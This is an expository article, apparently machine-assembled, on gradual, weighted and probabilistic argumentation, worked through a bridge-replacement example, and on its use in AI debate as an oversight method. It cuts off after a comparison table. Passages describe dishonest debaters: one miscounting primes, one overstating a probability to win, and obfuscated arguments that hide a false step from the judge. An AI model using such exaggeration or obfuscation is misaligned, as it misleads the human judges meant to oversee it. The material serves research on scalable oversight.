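# Graded argument strength: gradual, weighted and probabilistic argumentation, and its use in AI debate

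## Argument graphs, accept-or-reject verdicts and debates about uncertain claims

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a set of arguments and applies a fixed rule to determine which are acceptable. The arguments form an argument graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow wherever one attacks or supports another. Under the classical rules, each argument is accepted, rejected or left undecided. Later methods instead assign each argument a degree of strength or a probability, because much of the evidence people argue over is stronger or weaker without being decisive.

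AI debate, a method for overseeing AI systems, faces the same difficulty. Two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, usually a person, whose decision sets their reward. Scoring the debate as a win or a loss is natural when the question has a definite answer that the debaters can lead the judge to. But on many questions, an honest debater can only show that a claim is likely. Nobody can prove today, for example, that a bridge will wear out within ten years. Whether graded methods would serve such debates better depends first on how accept-or-reject verdicts treat uncertain evidence.

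### Attack, defence and the grounded labelling

The standard theory comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung's framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack which. It leaves out the arguments' premises and wording. In his opening example, two people, I and A, whose countries are at war, argue about who is blocking negotiations. I blames A's government because it does not recognise I's government (argument i1). A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either (a). I answers that A's government is a terrorist government (i2), which would justify refusing to recognise it. In the graph, i1 and a attack each other, and i2 attacks a.

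Dung defines his verdicts in terms of defence. A set of arguments defends an argument if, for each of its attackers, some member of the set attacks that attacker. From this he derives several kinds of answer, and the most cautious is the grounded extension. To find it in a finite graph, we start with the empty set, which defends only the arguments that have no attackers. We add those arguments, then add whatever the enlarged set defends, and repeat until there is nothing new to add. In symbols, if F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, the grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. In the quarrel, the first step gives {i2}. The second adds i1, because i2 attacks i1's only attacker, and the third adds nothing, so speaker I, who had the last word, wins.

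The same result can be written as labels. An argument is *in* if all its attackers are out (so an argument without attackers is in from the start), *out* if at least one attacker is in, and *undecided* if the procedure stops before reaching it. Dung's second example has two undecided arguments: Nixon was a Republican, so he was not a pacifist; and Nixon was a Quaker, so he was a pacifist. They attack each other, so neither can be labelled in until the other is out, and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines a less cautious alternative, the preferred extension, as a largest possible set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together defend every member. The Nixon graph has two of these, one for each side. An advantage of the grounded extension is that every graph has exactly one.

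The grounded verdict can also be read as the result of a two-player game that resembles a debate. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) uses a version in which a proponent puts forward an argument, an opponent plays its attackers, and the proponent answers each attacker with an argument that attacks it. The original argument belongs to the grounded extension if the proponent has a strategy that answers every move by the opponent and brings every line of the dispute to an end, so a circular defence does not count.

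### Support arrows and base scores

Dung's graphs contain only attacks. Potyka's (2020) tutorial slides, *Explainable and Computationally Efficient Decision Making with Quantitative Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, describe two later additions. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex added support arrows in 2005, because people weigh the arguments for a claim as well as those against it. Other researchers added numbers, because people often lean towards accepting or rejecting an argument without doing so fully. Each argument starts with a base score, usually between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. An argument graph with attacks, supports and base scores is called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF.

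In one application that Potyka presents, a social media dispute about which of two phones is better, the base scores come from readers' votes. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses language models instead. A model reads the transcript of a debate, writes an argument from each speaker's standpoint and labels it as supporting or attacking the claim at issue. A model also scores the candidate answer itself. In both cases the base scores are inputs, and the rule that combines them cannot distinguish a careful estimate from a careless one.

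### The bridge

A small invented example shows what the accept-or-reject theory leaves out. A council is deciding whether to set money aside for a new bridge.

| Argument | Content | Place in the graph | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | The bridge will need replacing within ten years. | the claim at issue | 0.5 |
| s | An inspection found cracks in two girders. | supports c | 0.8 |
| a | The cracks are only in the paint. | attacks c | 0.6 |
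| b | That reading came from photographs, not tests. | attacks a | 0.5 |

The grounded labelling takes three steps. Nothing attacks b, so b is in. Since b attacks a, a is out. The only attacker of c is a, which is out, so c is in. In the game, the proponent plays c, the opponent plays a, the proponent plays b, and the opponent has nothing left to play. The supporter s is also in because nothing attacks it, but it does not affect the result.

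So the council hears that the claim stands and the objection falls. Yet the objection, a, has a base score of 0.6, and b, the argument that defeats it, has a base score of 0.5. Lowering b's score to 0.05 would not change the verdict, because the labelling does not use base scores. Deleting b would reverse the verdict, so that a is in and c is out. The verdict therefore depends on the presence of b, however doubtful b is. Deleting s, the only positive evidence that anything is wrong with the bridge, would change nothing. Accepting c in this sense means that c has survived the objections raised, which is much weaker than finding it probable.

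The step from b to a has a second weakness. Even if b is true and nobody did any tests, the cracks might still be only in the paint. Photographs are poor evidence for that reading, but they are not evidence against it. An attack arrow in Dung's sense cannot represent this, because accepting b means rejecting a.

The third label, "undecided", does not help with uncertain claims. Suppose the inspectors reply that their photographs are as good as tests, and this reply and b attack each other. Now both are undecided, a is undecided because of b, and c is undecided because of a. The verdict changed because the two arguments attack each other, and it would have changed in the same way whether the reply was weak or excellent.

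Adding more arguments to the graph is often good advice, but it only postpones the problem of doubtful ones. A defender of the classical theory can answer that if b is doubtful, there must be reasons for the doubt, and those reasons belong in the graph as arguments. But the added arguments will be doubtful too, and eventually the reasons run out, leaving only an inspector's judgement that something is about as likely as not. The council does have to decide yes or no, but it would decide better if it knew whether a yes was narrow.

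### AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to win as often as possible. The proposal depends on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which the paper leaves to be tested by experiment.

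A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument instead of covering every consideration. For example, when a traveller asks where to go on holiday, one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both agents play well, they end up following the line of argument that decides the question. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about Go moves he could not evaluate himself by watching one game between two strong players.

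The rules of a recursive debate narrow the disagreement round by round. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, describes one version. In each round, both debaters back their position with a few claims and raise objections to the other's. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and this continues until the debate reaches a depth limit or no challenged objections remain. The judge then rules on the last disagreement, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate. In a miniature example, a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one counts eight. The next round is about whether there are five primes up to 10 or four, and the last is about whether there are two from 6 to 10 or one. The judge can settle this by checking five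 numbers, of which only 7 is prime.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example closer to the intended use. One AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value; the author traces through the function; the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library; the author cites the library's documentation; the reviewer objects that the installed version differs from the documented one. A person can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the code. (The title refers to a known weakness of recursive debate, the obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into subclaims so that neither side can find the faulty one.)

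The prime-counting example works because the count up to 20 is the sum of the counts over the two halves. If the claimed total is wrong, the claimed count for at least one half must be wrong too. The error carries down in this way from round to round, so the judge's ruling on the final claim settles the original question.

Suppose the two agents debate the bridge. One defends c, the other objects that the cracks are only in the paint, and the first replies that this assessment was based on photographs. The judge confirms this in the inspection report. If the last round decides the debate, c wins. But the judge has learned only that one reason for optimism is weaker than it looked, so a verdict for c overstates the evidence, as the grounded labelling does.

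Irving and colleagues let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's points. They call this rule "subtle" for an argument that builds a strong case out of several weak pieces of evidence. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater has overstated it. An agent could then put forward the paint theory at 60%, and the photographs would count against it only to the extent that they show 60% is too high. They also say that debate can bring together several lines of evidence when these combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether this works in general. They consider letting the judge award any score between −1 and 1, chiefly to give a debater who is behind less reason to gamble. They did not test any of these ideas on natural-language debates.

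Later theory has mostly kept a judge who answers yes or no. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, model human judgement as an oracle that returns 0 or 1 for each question. In their strictest scheme, a claim holds only if all its subclaims hold, but they also allow looser rules. For example, a claim can hold if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. One bad paper then need not defeat the claim, though each paper is still treated as either right or wrong.

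Experimenters have been more willing to let judges be unsure. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) collected probabilities from its human judges, so a judge who learned little from a confusing debate could report low confidence. The results of such experiments are moderately encouraging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which sums up several of them, reports that judges do worse with a single AI adviser than with a debate if the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) cites earlier work in which non-expert judges reached up to 88% accuracy. That figure comes from questions about the content of a text, which have a right answer that the judge merely cannot see, so it is weak evidence about claims like c, for which the debaters do not have the answer either.

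### Uncertain claims and claims about a probability

The bridge claim is easily confused with the claim that "it is at least 70% likely that the bridge will need replacing within ten years." The bridge claim is about the bridge itself. In ten years it will turn out to have been true or false, and until then one can only hold it with some credence, or degree of belief. The likelihood claim is about what the evidence warrants now, so it may be correct even if the bridge doesn't need replacing within ten years.

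A claim can be uncertain even when a claim about its probability is certain. For a fair die, "The next throw will come up five or lower" is uncertain, but "It is at least 80% likely that the next throw will come up five or lower" is certain, because the chance is five in six. An opponent who points out that the die may land on six gives a reason not to be sure of the first claim, but no reason to doubt the second.

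Accept-or-reject verdicts suit the second kind better, because the claim itself states the uncertainty and a judge can simply accept or reject it. In the bridge example, though, this leaves the judge to decide whether the evidence warrants 70% or only 65%, and no inspection report gives that number. Assigning c a strength of 0.7 is also not the same as accepting the 70% claim, unless there is a reason to interpret the strength as a probability.

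Once debaters state probabilities, the reward also has to change. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano give an example where the honest probability of a claim is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the claim turns out true, the dishonest answer was closer, so a judge who picks the better answer will prefer it 98% of the time, and training debaters to win will teach them overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano propose rewarding debaters with a proper scoring rule, under which giving the honest probability earns the highest expected score. Compared with an honest debater, one who exaggerates then scores slightly better in 98 of 100 cases and much worse in the other two.

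Researchers have proposed four ways to score a debate about a claim like c. The most conservative keeps accept-or-reject verdicts but ignores weak attacks as long as their total weight stays within a cap, called the inconsistency budget. Gradual semantics gives each argument a final strength, computed from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. Epistemic probabilistic argumentation defines an argument's strength as the probability an agent assigns to the argument being sound. In prover-estimator debate, a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater breaks the claim into subclaims, the other assigns each a probability, and the first must then show where those probabilities are wrong.

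## Keeping accept-or-reject verdicts while tolerating weak attacks

A verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" has advantages that a graded score lacks. An inconsistency budget is meant to keep those advantages while tolerating weak attacks.

One reason to keep accept-or-reject verdicts is that they determine a winner. A debate that trains AI systems has to end in a reward, and if the reward is zero-sum, one side must get it. Another reason is that some arguments do fail at a single point. A proof with ninety-nine sound steps and one false step does not prove its conclusion. If a scoring rule only subtracted some strength for each objection, the proof could still score high after someone pointed out the false step. Irving and colleagues' rule that a debater wins by exposing one flaw is right for questions of this kind.

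The classical method also needs no invented numbers. Two analysts who draw the same graph will get the same grounded labelling. With a QBAF, they would also have to agree on base scores, which may be only a language model's guesses. The grounded labelling is also quick to compute, since the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of arguments.

Someone who holds this view can leave a weak attack out of the graph. But they then decide which attacks are too weak before drawing the graph, so its readers cannot see that decision. *Weighted argument systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) sets out in full a framework that makes the decision explicit.

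### Attack weights and the inconsistency budget

In a weighted argument system, every attack has a positive weight that represents how reluctant the user would be to disregard it. The user also chooses an inconsistency budget, β, which caps the total weight of the attacks that can be disregarded. A set of arguments is a β-grounded extension if it is the grounded extension of the graph that remains after deleting some attacks whose weights add up to at most β. With a budget of 0, no attacks can be deleted, so the only β-grounded extension is Dung's grounded extension. With a larger budget there may be several extensions, because the user can delete different sets of attacks or none at all. Dunne and colleagues rule out weights of zero because an opponent could then disregard the attack without using any of the budget.

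Their opening example is about a family deciding whether to buy a house. The argument for buying is that the house is affordable, large enough and in a good location. The argument against is that it has subsidence that would be ruinously expensive to fix. The arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty. But the subsidence is a much better reason to ignore the location than the reverse. Suppose the subsidence argument's attack weighs 5 and the reverse attack weighs 1. A budget of 1 is then enough to accept the case against buying, while accepting the case for buying needs a budget of 5.

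Both arguments about the house are strong, which is why Dunne and colleagues put weights on attacks rather than arguments. This also helps with the bridge example, where the use of photographs (b) is a weak objection to the paint theory (a) even if b is certainly true. A low weight on the attack from b to a can represent that weakness.

Each attack's weight here is its attacker's base score, which keeps the numbers comparable with the earlier table. The attack from b on a weighs 0.5, and the attack from a on c, the claim that the bridge will need replacing within ten years, weighs 0.6. The inspection finding s has no attackers, so it belongs to every extension.

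| Budget | Attacks the council can ignore | Grounded extensions |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none | {b, c, s} |
| 0.5 to just under 0.6 | b on a | {b, c, s} and {a, b, s} |
| 0.6 to just under 1.1 | either one, but not both | {b, c, s} and {a, b, s} |
| 1.1 or more | both | {b, c, s}, {a, b, s} and {a, b, c, s} |

At a budget of 0, c is accepted, as before. From 0.5, the council can ignore b's attack, so that a is accepted and c is rejected. Ignoring a's attack on c instead uses 0.6 of the budget and gives the same result as a budget of 0, because c was already accepted. From 1.1, the council can ignore both attacks and accept all four arguments together, even though a and c conflict.

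### The smallest budget as a measure of strength

Any argument gets into some extension if the budget is large enough, so the smallest budget that achieves this can measure its strength. A smaller budget means a stronger argument, so c, which needs 0, is stronger than a, which needs 0.5. This measure grades the arguments that the classical rules reject, but all the arguments they accept score 0.

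We can grade the winning arguments by the smallest budget at which each drops out of at least one extension. For c, that budget is 0.5. If b's base score were only 0.05, it would fall to 0.05, and the council would know that its yes was narrow. Deleting s would still change nothing, because a weighted argument system has no support arrows.

*Inconsistency Tolerance in Weighted Argument Systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the work, shows such a margin in a medical case. The argument that a patient needs bypass surgery now has one attacker, the argument that the patient will die in theatre. Two arguments attack that one: without surgery the patient will die within a week, and the patient's heart will be impaired. An attack's weight is the penalty for the harm its attacker describes, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Death in theatre has a penalty of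 100 and a probability of 0.5, so its attack weighs 50. The two replies weigh 89.9 and 5. Rejecting surgery means ignoring both replies, which requires a budget of 94.9. If death in theatre has a probability of 0.9 and death without surgery only 0.1, the replies weigh about 10 and 5, and a budget of 15 is enough to reject surgery.

Dunne and colleagues also suggest ranking arguments by the number of extensions they belong to at a given budget. This ranking is less informative in the bridge example, because a and c tie at a budget of 1.1, each belonging to two of the three extensions.

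### What the weights can stand for

The method requires only that the weights are positive and that adding them makes sense, so they can naturally be read as votes. Suppose most voters prefer option A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. If each option attacks every other with a weight equal to the share of voters who prefer the attacker, every option has attackers and the grounded extension is empty. The option that can be accepted by ignoring the least total attack weight is then the one with the smallest total share of votes against it.

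A weight can also measure how much two arguments contradict each other. If an argument assumes three things, Dunne and colleagues give a weight of 1/3 to an attack that denies one of them and a weight of 1 to an attack that denies all three. In their 2009 version, a weight can also be the decision-maker's degree of belief that the attacked argument is false if the attacking argument is true.

The weights may also simply rank attacks by the kind of evidence behind them. Dunne and colleagues take an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which ranks studies of human populations above animal studies, and animal studies above laboratory assays, when it judges whether a chemical causes cancer. They give a weight of 100 to attacks between arguments based on the same kind of evidence. A human study attacks an animal study with weight 125 and an assay with weight 150, and the reverse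 attacks weigh 75 and 50.

They say that only the relative sizes of the weights matter here, but a ranking isn't enough when a budget limits the sum of the weights. An animal study's attack and an assay's attack on a human study together weigh 125, as much as one human study's attack on an animal study. If we renumber the five weights from 1 to 5 in the same order, the pair weighs 3 and the single attack weighs 4, so a budget of 3 would cover the pair but not the single attack.

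### How hard the computation is

Budgets make the grounded extension much harder to compute. Checking whether at least one extension within the budget contains a given argument is NP-complete. A proposed set of attacks to delete is easy to check, but no known method finds a working set quickly in every case. Checking that all extensions within the budget contain the argument is coNP-complete, which means a counterexample is easy to check but may be hard to find. The difficulty is in choosing which attacks to delete, since a graph with twenty attacks has over a million possible sets of deletions.

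Dunne and colleagues prove the first result by turning a standard logic puzzle into an argument graph. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a formula. For each variable, the graph has two arguments, "true" and "false", which attack each other with weight 1. Every other attack has a weight greater than the whole budget of n. Getting the argument for the formula accepted requires deleting exactly one of the two attacks for each variable, which amounts to choosing the variable's value. A method that always solved the budget problem quickly would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too. With a modified construction, they show that both checks stay hard even when the graph has no loops, which is the easiest case in the classical theory.

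These are worst cases, and many debates have a simpler shape. If each new argument attacks exactly one earlier argument, the graph is a tree, and the smallest budget is quick to compute. The calculation starts from the last replies, which need no budget because nothing attacks them. For an earlier argument, each attack can be either ignored, which uses budget equal to its weight, or countered by accepting an argument that attacks the attacker, which uses whatever budget that argument needs. The calculation takes the smaller amount for each attack and adds these up. In the bridge example, a needs a budget of 0.5, because nothing attacks b and so b's attack has to be ignored. The claim c needs the lesser of 0.6 (ignoring a's attack) and 0 (accepting b), which is 0. The same method works for other loop-free graphs whose arguments divide into two camps with no attacks inside either camp. For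 the remaining graphs, Dunne and colleagues express the search for the deletions with the lowest total weight as a mixed integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem for which solvers exist.

### Other ways to discount an attack

Martinez, Garcia and Simari proposed attacks of varied strength in 2008. According to Dunne and colleagues, the method ranks attacks by strength without giving them numbers, and the user can require every defence to be stronger than the attack it answers. In the bridge example, the council may rank b's attack on a below a's attack on c. If it also requires stronger defences, b no longer defends c, and c is not accepted. With a budget of 0, b's weak attack still defeats a completely, so c is accepted. A larger budget only lets the council see what would follow if it ignored that attack.

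Later work has generalised how weights combine. *ConArg* (Bistarelli and Santini, 2012) treats the search for extensions as a constraint problem, with one variable per argument for whether to accept it. The weights enter through a semiring, an algebraic structure that fixes how to combine two values and which of two values is better. With one semiring, the program adds up the weights, as Dunne and colleagues do. With others, it multiplies probabilities or takes the worst of several degrees of satisfaction. The same solver can therefore handle several interpretations of the weights, but the user has to choose one.

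*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) derives the weights of attacks from the content of the arguments. An argument here is a deduction from assumptions and facts. The assumptions are ethical principles, which other arguments can attack. Only the facts of the case have weights, and in the paper's program an attack weighs as much as the lightest fact behind it. The program shows the user the possible solutions to a dilemma with the cost of each, and the user judges how serious a violation to accept.

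Their program also compares the budget with the weight of the heaviest ignored attack, not with the sum of the weights. In the bridge example, a budget of 0.6 would then be enough to ignore both attacks, whereas the sum requires 1.1. Taking the maximum solves the problem with ranked evidence, since only the order of the weights matters. But it also lets someone who may ignore one attack of a given weight ignore any number of them, even when they are independent and persuasive as a group. In *Admissibility in Strength-Based Argumentation*, Bacquey, Mailly and colleagues study a framework for the opposite case, in which several attackers together defeat an argument that none could defeat alone.

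### Who sets the budget, and what it measures

Once attacks have weights, a two-valued verdict also depends on invented numbers. A graph with n arguments can have up to n² attacks, so there may be far more weights to estimate than there would be base scores. Hunter (2017), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Argument Graphs*, does not count the weighted approach as a measure of inconsistency, because the weights come from outside the graph.

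The budget is another number to choose, and whoever chooses it can influence the verdict. A council member who wants the bridge money set aside would propose a budget of 0.4, under which c is in every extension. One who wants to keep the money would propose 0.5 and point to the extension that rejects c. An alternative to fixing a budget in advance is to report the smallest budget that rescues each argument and the smallest that overturns it. This works well for a council, which can look at the numbers and then decide. It helps less in training AI debaters, because the reward has to be computed from the numbers by a rule set beforehand.

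Suppose the debater defending c wins if c is in every extension within a budget of 0.5. That debater wins if the judge gives b's attack a weight of 0.51 but loses if the weight is 0.50. The whole reward can depend on a difference of 0.01, which is finer than any judge could estimate, and the debaters would do best to argue about that difference. The problem may be worse in large graphs, where a small increase in the budget might bring in many arguments at once. Dunne and colleagues list this possibility as a question for future experiments.

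Any yes-or-no decision has a threshold somewhere, but the smallest budget changes gradually. If b's attack loses a hundredth of its weight, c's margin falls by a hundredth. A training scheme could avoid a sudden change at the threshold by rewarding debaters in proportion to the margin. But this gives up the two-valued verdict, which was kept because it produces a clear winner.

A budget also does not measure how likely a claim is. The arguments b, c and s all need a budget of 0 to be accepted, although their base scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The budget measures how much conflict one must overlook to hold a position, so an implausible claim that nobody has attacked would also need a budget of 0.

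Even if the weights are read as probabilities, the smallest budget for an argument still reflects only the weight of the attacks that are ignored, not the risk that the attacks defending the argument will fail. Suppose b's attack on a succeeds with probability 0.5, a's attack on c succeeds with probability 0.6, and the two are independent. Then c is rejected only if b's attack fails and a's succeeds, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so c is accepted with probability 0.7. The smallest budget for c is 0, just as it would be if b's attack were certain to succeed.

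Dunne and colleagues do not claim that a budget measures likelihood, and in some disputes the amount of conflict is what matters. A committee that has to issue a joint statement may care most about how many objections it would have to override. The bridge council, however, wants to know how likely the bridge is to need replacing. It could not learn this even from the figure of 0.7, which is only the chance that c survives the objections and does not reflect the cracks in the girders.

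## Computing a degree of strength from attackers and supporters

In a gradual semantics, supporters raise an argument's strength and attackers lower it, so attacks that could be disregarded under an inconsistency budget still count. The final strength is usually a number between 0 and 1.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*, give two reasons for preferring degrees of strength. The first is that an attack does not always defeat its target. "Tweety is a bird, therefore it flies" fails completely once we learn that Tweety is a penguin. But if Paula wants to eat at Senor Taco because it has the best Mexican food, and Paul says the food is much better somewhere else, his opinion weakens Paula's argument but doesn't defeat it. The second reason is that versions of Dung's accept-or-reject method with added support arrows accept every argument in a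 graph without attacks, so an argument with several supporters does no better than one with none.

### From the h-categoriser to DF-QuAD

An early formula of this kind is the h-categoriser, which Besnard and Hunter published in 2001 in *A logic-based theory of deductive arguments*. It applies to a tree in which each argument attacks the one above it. An argument without attackers has strength 1, and any other argument has strength

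1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths).

In the bridge example, b (the reading came from photographs) has strength 1. The paint theory a has strength 1/2, and the claim c that the bridge will need replacing has strength 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. Under the grounded labelling, b's attack defeated a, so c was fully accepted. With graded strengths, a keeps half its strength and still weakens c, which seems right for a theory that someone has questioned but not refuted.

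The h-categoriser has no support arrows and no base scores. Amgoud, Cayrol and colleagues published a version with supporters in 2008. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, write it as 1/(1 + A) − 1/(1 + S), where A is the total strength of the attackers and S is that of the supporters. Strengths run from −1 to 1, and the method rescales them to between 0 and 1 before adding them up. The bridge claim's strength is 0.08, just above neutral. The inspection finding s now counts in the claim's favour, but only as much as any other unattacked argument would.

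QuAD, short for quantitative argumentation debate, added base scores. Baroni, Romano and colleagues published it in 2015 as a way to compare design alternatives. It calculates the effects of attackers and supporters separately, starting from the argument's base score w. On the attack side, w is multiplied by (1 − x) for each attacker of strength x. On the support side, the gap between w and 1 is multiplied by (1 − x) for each supporter of strength x. If an argument has both attackers and supporters, QuAD averages the two results. For c, the attack side gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, the support side gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the average is 0.625.

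The averaging causes a sudden jump. If nobody had raised the paint theory, c would have no attackers and a strength of 0.9. Adding an attacker with a strength of only 0.001 would trigger the averaging and cut c to about 0.70. Amgoud and Ben-Naim found another oddity in an argument with one supporter of strength 0.8 and two attackers of strengths 0.8 and 0.9. If the argument's base score is 0.7, its strength falls to 0.477, as one would expect, but if its base score is 0.2, its strength rises to 0.422, even though the attackers outnumber the supporter and are at least as strong.

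DF-QuAD, the "discontinuity-free" version that Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced in 2016, removes both problems by comparing the two sides before it changes the base score. It combines the strengths x₁, x₂, …, xₖ of the arguments on one side into

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ),

which is 0 if there are no arguments on that side. Two supporters of strength 0.8, for example, combine to 0.96. Subtracting the combined attack from the combined support gives the net support, N, which lies between −1 and 1. The final strength is then

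w + (1 − w)N if N is positive or zero, and
w + wN if N is negative.

A net support of 0.5 therefore moves an argument's strength halfway from its base score to 1, and a net support of −0.5 moves it halfway to 0. In the bridge example, a has a base score of 0.6 and one attacker of strength 0.5, so its final strength is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The claim c has a base score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.30, so its net support is 0.5 and its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

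Rago and colleagues also adapted the formula to graphs without base scores by setting every base score to 0.5. This gives the bridge claim a strength of 0.625. The council doesn't have to estimate anything, but the finding of cracks starts out no stronger than the objection about photographs.

### Aggregation, then influence

DF-QuAD computes an argument's strength in two steps. An aggregation function combines the strengths of the argument's attackers and supporters into one number, and an influence function then moves the argument's base score up or down according to that number. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) showed that the other formulas then in use for graphs with attacks and supports follow the same two steps. Every argument starts with its base score as its strength. Each round applies both functions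 to all the arguments at once, and the rounds continue until no strength changes. With DF-QuAD, the bridge example takes two rounds.

| | b | a | s | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Round 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Round 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Round 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The first round computes c's strength from a's base score of 0.6, because b's attack has not yet reduced a's strength. The second round uses a's new strength of 0.30. The third round changes nothing, so the strengths from the second round are final.

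Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation*, proves that a graph without loops needs only one pass if we compute each argument's strength after those of its attackers and supporters. Here that means b and s, then a, then c. In a debate where every new argument responds to one earlier argument, we start from the last replies and work back to the claim. The time this takes is proportional to the size of the graph. If the graph has loops, the strengths may take many rounds to settle or may never settle.

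The functions used for the two steps can largely be chosen independently. Mossakowski and Neuhaus discuss five aggregation functions and five influence functions, which combine to give 25 semantics. One aggregation function, for example, counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter. They doubt that everyone will agree on a single semantics, because some of the choices are philosophical or depend on the application. Suppose readers vote on arguments, and scores can run from −1 (everyone rejects the argument) to 1 (everyone accepts it). A supporter that ends up below 0 could have no effect, or it could count against the claim it was meant to help. Mossakowski and Neuhaus leave this question open. It does not arise on a scale from 0 to 1, because a worthless supporter has strength 0 and adds nothing.

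### The Euler-based semantics and quadratic energy

*Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Munro, Bloch and Lesot, 2026) lists DF-QuAD, the Euler-based semantics and quadratic energy as the three most common gradual semantics. The last two use the same aggregation function, which is simpler than DF-QuAD's. It computes the net support N as the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths, so N has no upper or lower limit.

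Amgoud and Ben-Naim designed the Euler-based semantics to prevent what they call a "big jump". Someone argues that two restaurants are both Italian and the first serves good food, so the second does too. This is a weak analogy, with a base score of perhaps 0.1. A supporter adds that both restaurants use the same products. Even if that is certainly true, the chefs may be different, so the analogy should gain only a little. But under DF-QuAD, one supporter of strength 0.99 lifts it from 0.1 to 0.991. The Euler-based formula for the final strength is

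1 − (1 − w²) / (1 + w × e^N),

where e is about 2.718. At N = 0 this equals w. As N grows, the fraction shrinks and the strength approaches 1. As N falls, the strength approaches w² but never goes below it, so the paint theory, with a base score of 0.6, would keep a strength above 0.36 under any number of attacks. In the bridge example, N for a is −0.5 and e^−0.5 is about 0.607. The final strength of a is therefore 1 − 0.64/1.364, or about 0.531. For c, N is 0.8 − 0.531 = 0.269, which gives 1 − 0.75/1.654, or about 0.547.

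(Amgoud and Ben-Naim's 2018 article has 2 in place of e. This makes every move smaller, and the bridge example then gives 0.551 for a and 0.530 for c. Later papers mostly use e.)

The restaurant example supports limiting the effect of a single supporter if the low base score reflects a weak link between premises and conclusion. But a base score can also be low because nobody has any evidence yet. Suppose someone suspects a gas leak from a faint smell, and a reliable meter then detects gas. That single supporter should settle the matter. A formula can't distinguish these two cases from the base score alone, so one that prevents big jumps would keep the gas leak claim too weak.

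Quadratic energy is Potyka's alternative. In Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, the objections to the Euler-based semantics are that an argument with a base score of 0 or 1 can never move, and that attacks and supports of equal strength have unequal effects. Quadratic energy first turns the net support into an impact

h = N² / (1 + N²),

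which is 0 when N is 0 and approaches 1 as N grows in either direction. The final strength is then

w + (1 − w)h if N is positive, and
w − wh if N is negative.

So h is the fraction of the distance to 1 or to 0 that the argument's strength moves. For the paint theory, N is −0.5 and h is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so the strength of a falls from 0.6 to 0.48. For c, N is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 and h is about 0.093, so the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.093, or about 0.546.

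The word "energy" comes from a comparison with physics. Attackers push an argument's strength towards 0, supporters push it towards 1, and a force like gravity pulls it back towards its base score. The final strength is the point where these forces balance. Potyka's example is a decision to buy or sell shares in an electronics company, where both options start at 0.5. One expert argues that the company spent too much on its new phone and will have to cut research. This argument has a base score of 0.8 and supports selling, so selling gains strength at first. But other arguments attack the expert's argument and reduce its strength to 0.20, while buying grows stronger and attacks selling. The final strengths are 0.82 for buying and 0.36 for selling. A plot of the strengths over time lets a user see why selling first rose and then fell.

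### Why the same evidence gives different scores

Given the same graph and base scores, the three semantics all raise c above 0.5, but they otherwise differ a good deal.

| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, the paint theory | 0.300 | 0.480 | 0.531 |
| c, the bridge claim | 0.750 | 0.546 | 0.547 |
| c without the inspection finding s | 0.350 | 0.406 | 0.420 |
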